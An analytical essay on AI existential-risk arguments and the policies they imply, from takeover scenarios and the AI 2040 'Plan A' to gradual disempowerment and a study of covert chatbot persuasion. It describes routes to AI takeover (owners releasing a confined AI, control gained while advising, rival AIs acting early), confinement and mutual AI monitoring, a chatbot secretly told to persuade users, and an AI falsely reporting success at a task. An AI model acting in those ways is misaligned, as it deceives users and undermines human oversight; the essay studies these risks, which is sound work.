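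The reply shows that the number of steps alone doesn't discredit the estimate. Soares reaches 77% mostly because he disagrees with Carlsmith about alignment and about how well people would respond. Multiplying Carlsmith's figures for the first two premises gives only a 52% chance that systems people have strong reasons to build will arrive, and no arrangement of the remaining steps could raise the estimate above that.

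The third worry matters most for deciding what to do. Carlsmith describes catastrophes that could happen outside his chain. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or less sophisticated systems might seek power anyway. Removing the commercial incentive would not stop the curious researchers. A government that relies on breaking one link therefore needs to know which other routes to catastrophe bypass it.

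In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises focus on avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He worries that this focus makes estimates of the risk too low. It could also distort plans, because a policy that only kept humanity safe until 2070 would avoid the catastrophe Carlsmith describes without reaching the state Lifland wants. To reach that state, a cap on AI development would need some account of how it will end.

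### When there are many routes to a takeover

The list of safety measures changes if an AI could take power by several routes. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that "crucial capabilities" could bring catastrophe well before superintelligence. An AI might be unremarkable at most things but exceptionally good at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. Testers would then have to look for each dangerous skill separately, since an AI could have one and still fall under a limit on general intelligence. How much skill is dangerous also depends on the world's defences. Better vaccines and disease surveillance raise the level of biological skill an AI would need, so the list should also include public health measures.

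Locking an AI in also helps less than the classic story of escape suggests, because its owners may let it out. Sotala writes that they might do so for profit, because of competition, for crime or terrorism, because they believe confinement is wrong or are confident the AI is safe, or out of desperation, for example if they are close to death. An AI may also gain control while still confined. If it officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, employees may not risk their jobs by ignoring it. Preventing this requires secure computers and also rules about which decisions a company may leave to an AI, enforced by the company's board or a regulator.

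Several competing AIs might act sooner than a single one. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of seizing power today but expects its chance to drop to 2% once a rival system improves. It has a reason to try now, even though it will probably fail. Sotala worries that failed attempts could kill tens of millions of people and leave institutions less able to coordinate, which would make a later attempt more dangerous. Emergency planners would therefore have to prepare for repeated attacks by weaker systems too.

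These additions involve hospitals, company boards and civil defence agencies, so the list is no longer aimed mainly at a few laboratories. But they are still responses to a takeover, and Sotala does not rank them. When a reader asked about countermeasures, Sotala replied that they were hard to name because so much depended on how society and the technology developed. For example, regulation might help if many companies began to run their daily business with early AGI systems, but its details would depend on that scenario.

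### From AI 2027 to Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has made the most detailed attempt to turn takeover scenarios into a programme of action. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a race to superintelligence that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 the group followed it with a recommendation, Plan A. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

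Kokotajlo describes four principles. Governments would buy time by banning "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. Progress would be reversible, so that a collapse of the agreement would not leave everyone racing with far more computing power than before.

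In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in the late 2020s and send almost all AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. Alexander reports that the group expects the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. The group estimates that if China hid the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. From the early 2030s the governments gradually raise a shared ceiling on capabilities. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. During this period safety rests mainly on confinement. AI systems from different companies monitor one another, and the data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

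Each government would be able to destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal, so that progress could be reversed. Kokotajlo suggests building new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could disable them without starting a world war. The pause can continue past 2040 if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Plan A gives only a 5–20% chance that anything like it will happen.

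Such a deal could last only if each side had reason to hold back when the other did. In an example from Carlsmith's later essay, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country races to superintelligence and wins, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither races. If your rival is racing, you lower the danger by racing too, but if your rival holds back, racing raises it from 10% to 50%. Each country does best by matching the other, so an agreement to hold back can be stable. It would fail if either government rejected the 50% and 60% estimates.

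Carlsmith suggests deciding how long the slowdown should last by comparing how much another year of delay would reduce AI risk with the other dangers people face during that year. He puts the background risk of existential catastrophe from sources other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, another year is worthwhile when it lowers takeover risk from 20% to 18%, but not when the reduction is only 0.05 percentage points. By this test, he favours at least a few years of delay under ideal coordination. Alexander gives three further reasons to end the slowdown within a decade or two: treaties break down, hidden projects catch up, and better technology eventually lets small laboratories build dangerous AI.

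Plan A covers more than takeover. Kokotajlo ranks five problems from most to least worrying: loss of control, concentrated power, world war, job loss and misuse by terrorists. The plan addresses concentrated power mostly through transparency and by letting rivals catch up. Outsiders could check what values a company had trained into its models, and no single company or country would control the only advanced AI. Companies would keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, which helps stop terrorists from removing a model's safeguards.

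Carlsmith sees a difficulty with international safety checks, because a government won't show its best methods to inspectors who might pass them to a rival. Transparency helps with this too, since Plan A accepts that rivals will learn the methods. Kokotajlo admits this is a serious concession to China, and in the scenario the United States keeps an advantage in computing power in return.

Plan A responds to job loss with money and better information. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. A "citizen's dividend" gives each person $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035 as AI makes most goods cheap. Kokotajlo recognises that people without jobs may also lose political power. He hopes AI advisers and open research will help voters oversee their leaders.

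This is the less convincing half of Plan A. The plan's measures against concentrated power change who can build advanced AI, and companies and countries that catch up have some means of defending their position. But citizens who live on a dividend depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs their work, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear. With better information, those citizens can see when their government is neglecting them, but they have no new way to make it stop.

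Around 2040 in the scenario, aligned AI also receives control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected leaders continue to make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to help with a coup. This would protect people from a would-be dictator, but it would also permanently hand over the state's most important powers, and it would be safe only if the alignment work had succeeded.

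One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that private companies would still own the technology by then, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take the companies over. That would undo much of the dispersal of power that Plan A relies on. Axios' *First look* lists more immediate obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China.

### Agreed limits on capability

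In a later essay, Carlsmith favours something similar to Plan A's rising ceiling. Governments would set safety standards for each new level of capability and let developers go further once they had met them, instead of relying on one long pause. If unapproved projects were catching up, the standards might have to change.

Any such ceiling requires some way to measure capability. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words,

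perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word after reading the ones before it. In practice the units are often fragments of words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction.

If governments banned models that scored below a certain perplexity, laboratories might turn to more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at carrying out plans without making it better at predicting text. The limit would therefore leave developers free to improve one of the abilities that make the systems Carlsmith describes dangerous, which is a serious fault for someone worried about power-seeking AI.

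A limit on the computation used in training is simpler, but better algorithms would gradually weaken it. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained with a quarter as many sixteen months later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and he suggests designing the rules so that they tighten over time.

A third option is to limit how much computing power companies devote to research. In November the AI Futures Project (2026) recommended verified disclosures of how companies divide their computing power, then published a proposal to pace AI by reallocating it. In July Kokotajlo had given the example of a rule requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Carlsmith notes that research on algorithms relies heavily on computing power for experiments, which suggests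 that such a rule could slow progress even when training runs are small. Regulators would have to check what a company's chips were doing as well as how many it owned, and a company might try to pass off research as work for customers.

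## What actions does a broad-disruption argument recommend?

The actions a broad-disruption argument recommends depend on how much it explains about how the damage would happen. It does not identify a single chain of events that planners could break. If we know only that AI will change the world enormously, little follows except that people should look for ways to influence the change. An account of how small harms build up gives a reason to track them, and an account of why governments and companies might stop serving people gives a reason to reform those institutions.

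### Large impacts and leverage

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) lays out the broadest version in five steps. Advanced AI will probably affect the world more than other developments of its time. It is therefore more likely to change humanity's long-term course. All else equal, developments with larger effects on the future are more worth influencing. Some developments are harder to influence than others, but influencing AI currently looks possible. So AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

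The conclusion doesn't name an action, or even a direction. Someone who accepts it might try to slow AI down, speed it up or change who owns it. Most of the practical weight rests on the fourth step, because a large impact is no use to a planner who can't affect it. AI Impacts lists the objection that ease of influence matters as much as the size of the stakes, and that people should estimate it as a quantity instead of treating it as a possible exception. Roughly,

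value of effort ≈ (what is at stake) × (how far the effort can change the outcome)

Suppose AI matters ten times as much as some other problem, but a year's work on AI changes the outcome by only a hundredth as much. A year spent on the other problem is then worth ten times more. Another objection in the same list is that thinking about the size of impacts works best for ruling out trivial concerns, such as spending half an hour choosing a flavour of jam. It helps much less in choosing between work on AI and work on better institutions, since both are vast and one person's effect on either is tiny. A similar choice separates the takeover argument from the broader ones.

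In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) accepts that AI will probably be one of the most transformative technologies ever, but doubts that this alone is a reason to work on it. He asks what anyone could have done early in the history of the wheel, steel or electricity that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. They would have needed leverage, which he describes as finding something that could go either way, is likely to stay the way it goes far into the future, and has foreseeably good or bad results.

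Ngo guesses that AI offers more leverage than steam did, because it will develop faster than industry did, leaving power with fewer people during the transition. A few people are easier to influence than millions. If that is right, planners who accept the argument from large impacts would focus on the same few companies and governments as those who accept the takeover argument. But the concentration of power that would make AI easier to steer is also one of the problems in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040.

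Garfinkel turns to more specific dangers to find where action could affect the long-term future. Competition over AI might make war between great powers more likely, but he thought in 2018 that nobody had done enough research to know. He also thought that even a medium-sized war might not change the long-term future. Some decisions about AI might also become permanent, as parts of the US Constitution nearly have. But he could find few examples of decisions that had lasted for centuries, and people are bad at guessing what their descendants will want to keep. The remaining danger is accidents with very capable systems, which brings the argument back to AI takeover.

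Each of these would justify different work. Fear of war supports crisis hotlines and arms control, while fear of permanent mistakes supports rules that expire unless legislators renew them. Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance more promising than most areas, because they offered at least plausible ways to help and very few people worked on them. His objection shows that a planner needs to identify a mechanism as well as a large impact.

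### Vulnerability and exposure

People can also look for leverage in the society that a technology affects. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which they first presented in 2016, argue that research on existential risk concentrates too much on spectacular causes of death. They borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

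A hazard is an outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes human systems more likely to fail, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake threatens a town only if the town is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can't withstand the shaking. Although nobody can prevent the earthquake, the town can reduce its vulnerability by strengthening its buildings.

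Food is a better example of an existential vulnerability. Much of the world depends on a few species of staple crops, which farmers increasingly grow in uniform varieties. An engineered crop disease could therefore cause a global famine, whereas in a more varied system it would ruin one harvest among many. Governments could encourage farmers to grow a wider range of crops and fund research into alternative foods. They could do both without predicting which disease will appear, and alternative foods would also help if a volcanic eruption blocked out sunlight.

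Reducing vulnerability is attractive mainly because one reform can lower the risk from many hazards when they exploit the same weakness, whereas eliminating a single hazard leaves the rest. The advantage disappears if each hazard exploits a different weakness. Liu and colleagues also accept that some hazards are too powerful for resilience to matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. A superintelligent AI with the goal of killing everyone might be another.

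Their classification of vulnerabilities helps identify who should do what. Some vulnerabilities exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. Others result from careless construction, as when computers worldwide use chips with the same security flaw. Governments maintain some deliberately. For example, they keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which strengthens deterrence but makes an accidental war more likely. Engineers can build a missing defence or repair the chips, but reducing the readiness of missiles means persuading a government to give up some deterrence.

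People can also value the things that expose them to a risk. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the US government spent billions of dollars on rebuilding and gave residents incentives to return, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues don't blame the residents, who had reasons of history, identity and livelihood to go back. A hospital or an army might understand the danger of depending on AI and still decide the benefits are worth it.

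Liu and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, which helps society withstand harm, alongside mitigation, which tries to prevent the hazard. They warn that removing one dramatic hazard may produce only "symbolic" safety, because officials relax while society remains fragile. Adaptation can also backfire. For example, AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also reveal the hidden nuclear weapons on which deterrence depends or help a dictatorship find its opponents.

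### Monitoring harms as they accumulate

Kasirzadeh gives a more detailed account of how AI could make society fragile. She describes accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with decisive risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe.

Broad disruption begins with a small disturbance, such as an error in one AI system's output. Other systems use that output and pass the error on. Feedback then makes it worse, as when automated traders react to one another's sales and drive prices down further. Past a certain threshold, the whole system changes suddenly.

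In her "perfect storm" scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fabricated videos and messages are so convincing that people no longer know which sources to trust. In 2040 an AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation deepens divisions and hampers attempts to restore order, while AI systems in health care and communications begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

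No single agency is likely to notice this kind of decline. An electricity regulator might find a rise in attempted cyberattacks tolerable, and a banking regulator might think the same about unstable automated trading. If they shared their findings with election officials who had seen trust in public announcements collapse, all three might realise that the country could no longer recover easily from a blackout. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends centralised oversight of the most advanced AI, combined with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system. She also wants researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligence might fail, and to test her hypothesis with computer simulations.

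She considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is real, so a simpler model would miss some of the danger, and that monitoring can concentrate on critical thresholds and early signs of instability. But she admits that such monitoring needs significant development, and she leaves open how to set the thresholds. This is a serious practical gap, because without a threshold, the network could report that trust had fallen for the sixth year in a row, but a minister would not know from the report whether this was an emergency.

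Monitoring also doesn't reduce the risk unless somebody acts on the results. Bank regulators can order a bank to hold more capital, and a network of AI monitors would need comparable powers, such as the authority to suspend an automated trading system or require a hospital to keep staff who can work without AI. Kasirzadeh gives more detail about what the monitors should detect than about what they should be able to do in response.

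Critics may also point out that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. If those connections make collapse so dangerous, loosening some of them should help. Liu and colleagues list centralised, uniform electricity grids among the world's vulnerabilities for much the same reason. Cities could keep local backup power and banks could maintain payment systems that work offline, which would be useful even if the monitors missed every warning sign.

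### When institutions no longer need people

In Kasirzadeh's account, AI weakens institutions until they break. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that continue to work well but no longer serve people. They describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions just by being needed, since companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, although it is hard to appreciate because no society has been without it.

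About 60% of economic output in the United States goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply people with coffee because those people have money, which most of them earn by doing useful work. If AI does that work instead, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want.

Culture has always depended on human minds to spread ideas and customs, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting ideology could be. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

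States respond to their citizens partly because they need their taxes and cooperation. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. An automated security force might never refuse, and it could use surveillance to stop a protest before it began.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend four kinds of response.

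| Response | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measure disempowerment | Track AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws | Nobody has an outside standard for how well an institution serves people |
| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue | Companies and countries can profit by avoiding the limits |
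| Strengthen human influence | Make democratic processes faster and more representative, keep laws understandable, and develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests | More direct democracy could leave the state exposed to harmful changes in culture |
| Align whole systems | Study how a society of people, AI systems and institutions can continue to serve human values | Nobody has a convincing picture of what success would look like |

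Most of this work would fall to people who have little part in preventing a takeover. Statistical offices would collect the measurements, tax authorities would collect the revenue, and legislators and judges would have to keep the law understandable. Economists, political scientists and anthropologists would do much of the research.

The measurements could easily mislead. If a company must keep people in charge, it might have a manager sign every AI decision without reading any of them, and officially AI would make none of the company's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list how AI that helps people differs from AI that displaces them as an open research question. A doctor who approves a hundred AI diagnoses an hour has almost no influence over patients' treatment, unlike one who uses AI to check a diagnosis.

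The tax on AI revenue would be progressive. Governments would use some of the money for payments to citizens and some to subsidise human participation in important sectors. A payment, like the dividend in Plan A, lets someone buy food but doesn't make anyone need their work. A subsidy for courts or newspapers to employ people would preserve some of those workers' influence as well as their income, but it would cost more every time AI improved.

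Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits on AI "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". The limits sacrifice some of the benefits of AI, and the more they sacrifice, the more people gain by getting around them. A company that cares only about money will break a rule when

saving from breaking the rule > chance of being caught × fine

If removing human oversight saves a company $2 million a year and regulators have a 10% chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed $20 million to deter it. When better AI raises the saving to $20 million, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Regulators would have to keep raising fines or get much better at catching offenders.

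Countries face the same temptation. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits will need international coordination. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

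Kulveit and colleagues think even temporary limits could be an important step towards more lasting solutions, much as a slowdown in AI development gives alignment researchers more time. But a government that puts all its effort into limits and none into research on institutions will have nothing ready when the limits fail.

### What resistance changes

These recommendations assume that people won't stop the decline without a deliberate programme. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out feedback that could limit the harms, and expects much more opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on the use of AI in its industry. Workers threatened by AI today are often highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks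 they may be better able to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

Jedlička imagines two blocs. People who work for AI companies, or whose livelihoods depend on them, would defend the technology. People who had lost jobs or freedom because of it would oppose them, perhaps violently. The conflict might begin before AI became capable enough to justify it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect are strong enough to redirect its development.

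If Jedlička is right, planners should worry less about a smooth decline and more about upheaval, and they should protect people's ability to resist. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a gradual loss of control begins, and a 50% chance that strikes, elections or court cases then stop it. The risk of an unstopped loss of control is 15%. If new laws weaken unions and courts so much that resistance succeeds only 20% of the time, that risk rises to 24%, even though AI is no more dangerous. Jedlička doesn't offer such figures, but his argument gives planners a reason to protect the right to strike, independent courts and a free press as part of safety policy. But a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, so strikes may become less effective as automation advances.

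The objection also complicates the case for payments to citizens. Jedlička thinks hostile movements may form if governments don't deal with job losses and exclusion through redistribution, protected roles (jobs that only people may hold) or other measures. Generous payments could therefore prevent violence, but they might also quiet the opposition that would otherwise force a government to keep people in important positions. Protected roles look better because the people who hold them keep some bargaining power. Like other limits on AI, they would cost money and tempt employers to cheat.

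Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger employment protections and stricter AI rules than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. A single global plan to address gradual disempowerment might therefore suit none of them well. He would model the future as a set of branching paths, which suggests tracking strikes, protests and public opinion as well as AI's share of the economy. But the paths might not stay separate, because if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, countries that protect their workers will be under pressure to copy those that don't.

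People can't rely on resistance to solve the problem. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he uses them to illustrate a pattern without claiming that history will repeat itself. He also notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that humanity's past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee that it will escape the next one. He allows that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

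### A test of covert persuasion

Resistance would be much less likely if AI systems could change what people want without their noticing. Manipulation is one of the five groups of harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could give states unprecedented influence over citizens' beliefs. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a simple version of this mechanism in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

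Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot over the same period, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

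Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew, which counts against the idea that small doses of persuasion steadily add up, at least over eight weeks.

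The chatbot rarely had a chance to make its case. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% had still never seen it do so. But rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about

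0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The messages were also much shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This is an example of the negative feedback that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out. The feedback was weak, however, since these people didn't use the chatbot measurably less during the experiment or trust it less.

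Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and they think the effect would be smaller in a prominent election. But they gave the chatbot only a restrained written instruction, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade or feed it biased sources. Even a very small effect could decide a close vote.

The experiment also tests a narrower claim, that one chatbot can change people's minds about one policy in two months. Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture will change over many years as AI systems write more of what people read and become their friends and advisers, possibly without anyone intending to persuade them of anything. Testing that would require the kind of long-term measurements they recommend, such as how much popular content comes from AI and how close people's relationships with it become.

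The result suggests that secret instructions to chatbots are less dangerous than earlier experiments implied, because those experiments usually paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. It also supports a fairly cheap precaution. A chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so independent auditors can send it the same questions at regular intervals and check whether its answers become more political. A company that wanted a larger effect would need its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would be easier for auditors to detect.

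## Which actions do both framings support?

Independent audits appeal to people with very different fears about AI. Two groups with opposing forecasts endorsed them, along with other safety measures, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. The joint essay followed a July 2025 workshop at which Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

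Their agreement only partly answers whether narrow and broad arguments support the same actions. *AI 2027* makes a narrow-scenario argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scenario, but they don't argue that broad disruption will end in existential catastrophe. Nobody in the group makes Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment, so the shared list needs to be tested against it separately.

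### The forecasts behind the agreement

The two camps can agree on policy partly because they expect similar things in the next few years. Both expect AI to be a fairly normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, when AI takes over one task, people will probably move to another, and industries will hand over work slowly as they come to trust the systems. If strong AGI arrived within a decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor think the world would be far from normal.

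AI progress in 2026 has already exceeded some of these forecasts. One was that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Another forecast was that AI would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI, but models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

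Their warning about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has held up better. They thought that AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail at ordinary work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, as it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

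The failed forecasts suggest that the period in which both camps expect the same things may be shorter than the authors thought, but they don't refute the shared recommendations.

### What the two camps both want

Both camps think alignment remains unsolved and that companies will continue to produce misaligned systems, some of which will pass their tests. They want more research on how to read models' written reasoning, understand their internal workings, supervise work that people can't easily check, and predict models' behavior in unfamiliar situations. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider alignment essential for strong AGI because they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful but trust those other controls more. Their agreement therefore supports giving alignment research some of a funder's $100 million, but it doesn't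 settle whether that should be $20 million or $80 million.

Since nobody can rely on alignment, both sides would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. This precaution makes sense whether one fears a deceptive superintelligence or only expects AI to remain unreliable. Both sides think that in 2029 an AI asked to book a flight to Paris might still fail and then falsely report that it had succeeded. *AI 2027* expects developers to fix such flaws, probably within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, so they would probably want to keep the precaution for longer.

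Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. They disagree widely about future systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it, so they may want the restriction to be permanent. The *AI 2027* team has endorsed only a temporary restriction, saying in a footnote that handing over important decisions may make sense once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. In the Plan A scenario that Kokotajlo's group published eight months later, an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles by about 2040.

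The Asterisk essay is more specific about transparency. Developers would have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would evaluate models during and after training, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. For the *AI 2027* authors, these measures offer a chance to notice dangerous capabilities in time. Narayanan and Kapoor can support them because oversight is useful even if strong AGI never arrives. The essay doesn't say whether an auditor who found a serious problem could stop a release.

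Both camps want governments to hire people who can evaluate models and track how AI spreads through the economy. These people could also coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves. If a new model were unusually good at hacking, for example, officials could warn hospitals and power companies before the model became widely available. Kokotajlo's camp needs this expertise to detect when AI research is close to being automated, and Narayanan and Kapoor need it to see which harms appear as people adopt AI. Neither camp commits to a particular government response to a worrying finding.

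Both groups think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, which they call diffusion. It brings immediate benefits, teaches people about AI's weaknesses and helps defenders prepare for attacks that use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour diffusion because they think slow adoption is the main limit on AI's benefits. Neither group recommends "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". Diffusion includes both a hospital buying a tool for reading scans and a hospital letting AI decide whom to treat, but the second may break the rule about critical systems.

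Finally, they agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* considers such an explosion possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to slow it down, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Both sides can therefore agree that secrecy would be dangerous. They have not agreed on how to handle an explosion that happens in public. Plan A would ban it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor generally oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands.

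### A danger that neither camp represents

In Kulveit and colleagues' gradual account, people lose their influence through the diffusion of AI. The Asterisk essay presents it as reassuring that industries will hand over tasks only as they become convinced that AI is reliable, but in the gradual account, that reliability makes it attractive to hand over the next task.

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI that does exactly what the bank intends. Auditors approve the system, the bank publishes its safety report, and regulators understand how it works. Little changes if only one bank does this, but if most employers replace their staff this way, workers lose much of their bargaining power even though every company has followed the shared recommendations.

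| Shared recommendation | Likely effect on gradual disempowerment | What would make it more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Limited, since an obedient AI can still replace people | Research on keeping institutions responsive to people |
| Treating AI as possibly misaligned | Limited, for the same reason | Caution about dependence as well as misbehaviour |
| Keeping AI out of critical decisions | Helpful while the rule lasts | Coverage of many small decisions that add up |
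| Transparency and auditing | Helpful if companies report the right things | Figures on the jobs and decisions AI has taken over |
| Government expertise | Helpful | Economists and statisticians as well as AI engineers |
| Diffusion | Possibly harmful | A preference for uses that keep people needed |
| No secret intelligence explosion | Helpful, because institutions get more time to adapt | Attention to slow changes that nobody is hiding |

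Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the worry about diffusion that they expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years, so displaced workers could still do useful work. This reply fails if strong AGI arrives, because a system that matches the best humans at learning would also be better at any new work that appeared. Whether diffusion is safe depends mainly on how long people can keep finding work that others need from them.

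*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the American policy institute RAND, proposes that organisations track how many people remain in the groups whose agreement settles a decision. Organisations would also check whether they could return those decisions to people, which requires keeping human expertise and institutional knowledge. A hospital could test this by switching off its AI systems for a day to see whether staff could still run the wards.

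Boudreaux also worked on the broader *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which argues that humanity needs two things to realise AI's benefits. The first is a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals. The second is a global security arrangement that keeps rival powers stable enough to build that coexistence. The paper starts much closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concern than the Asterisk essay does. Boudreaux writes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there "might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency.

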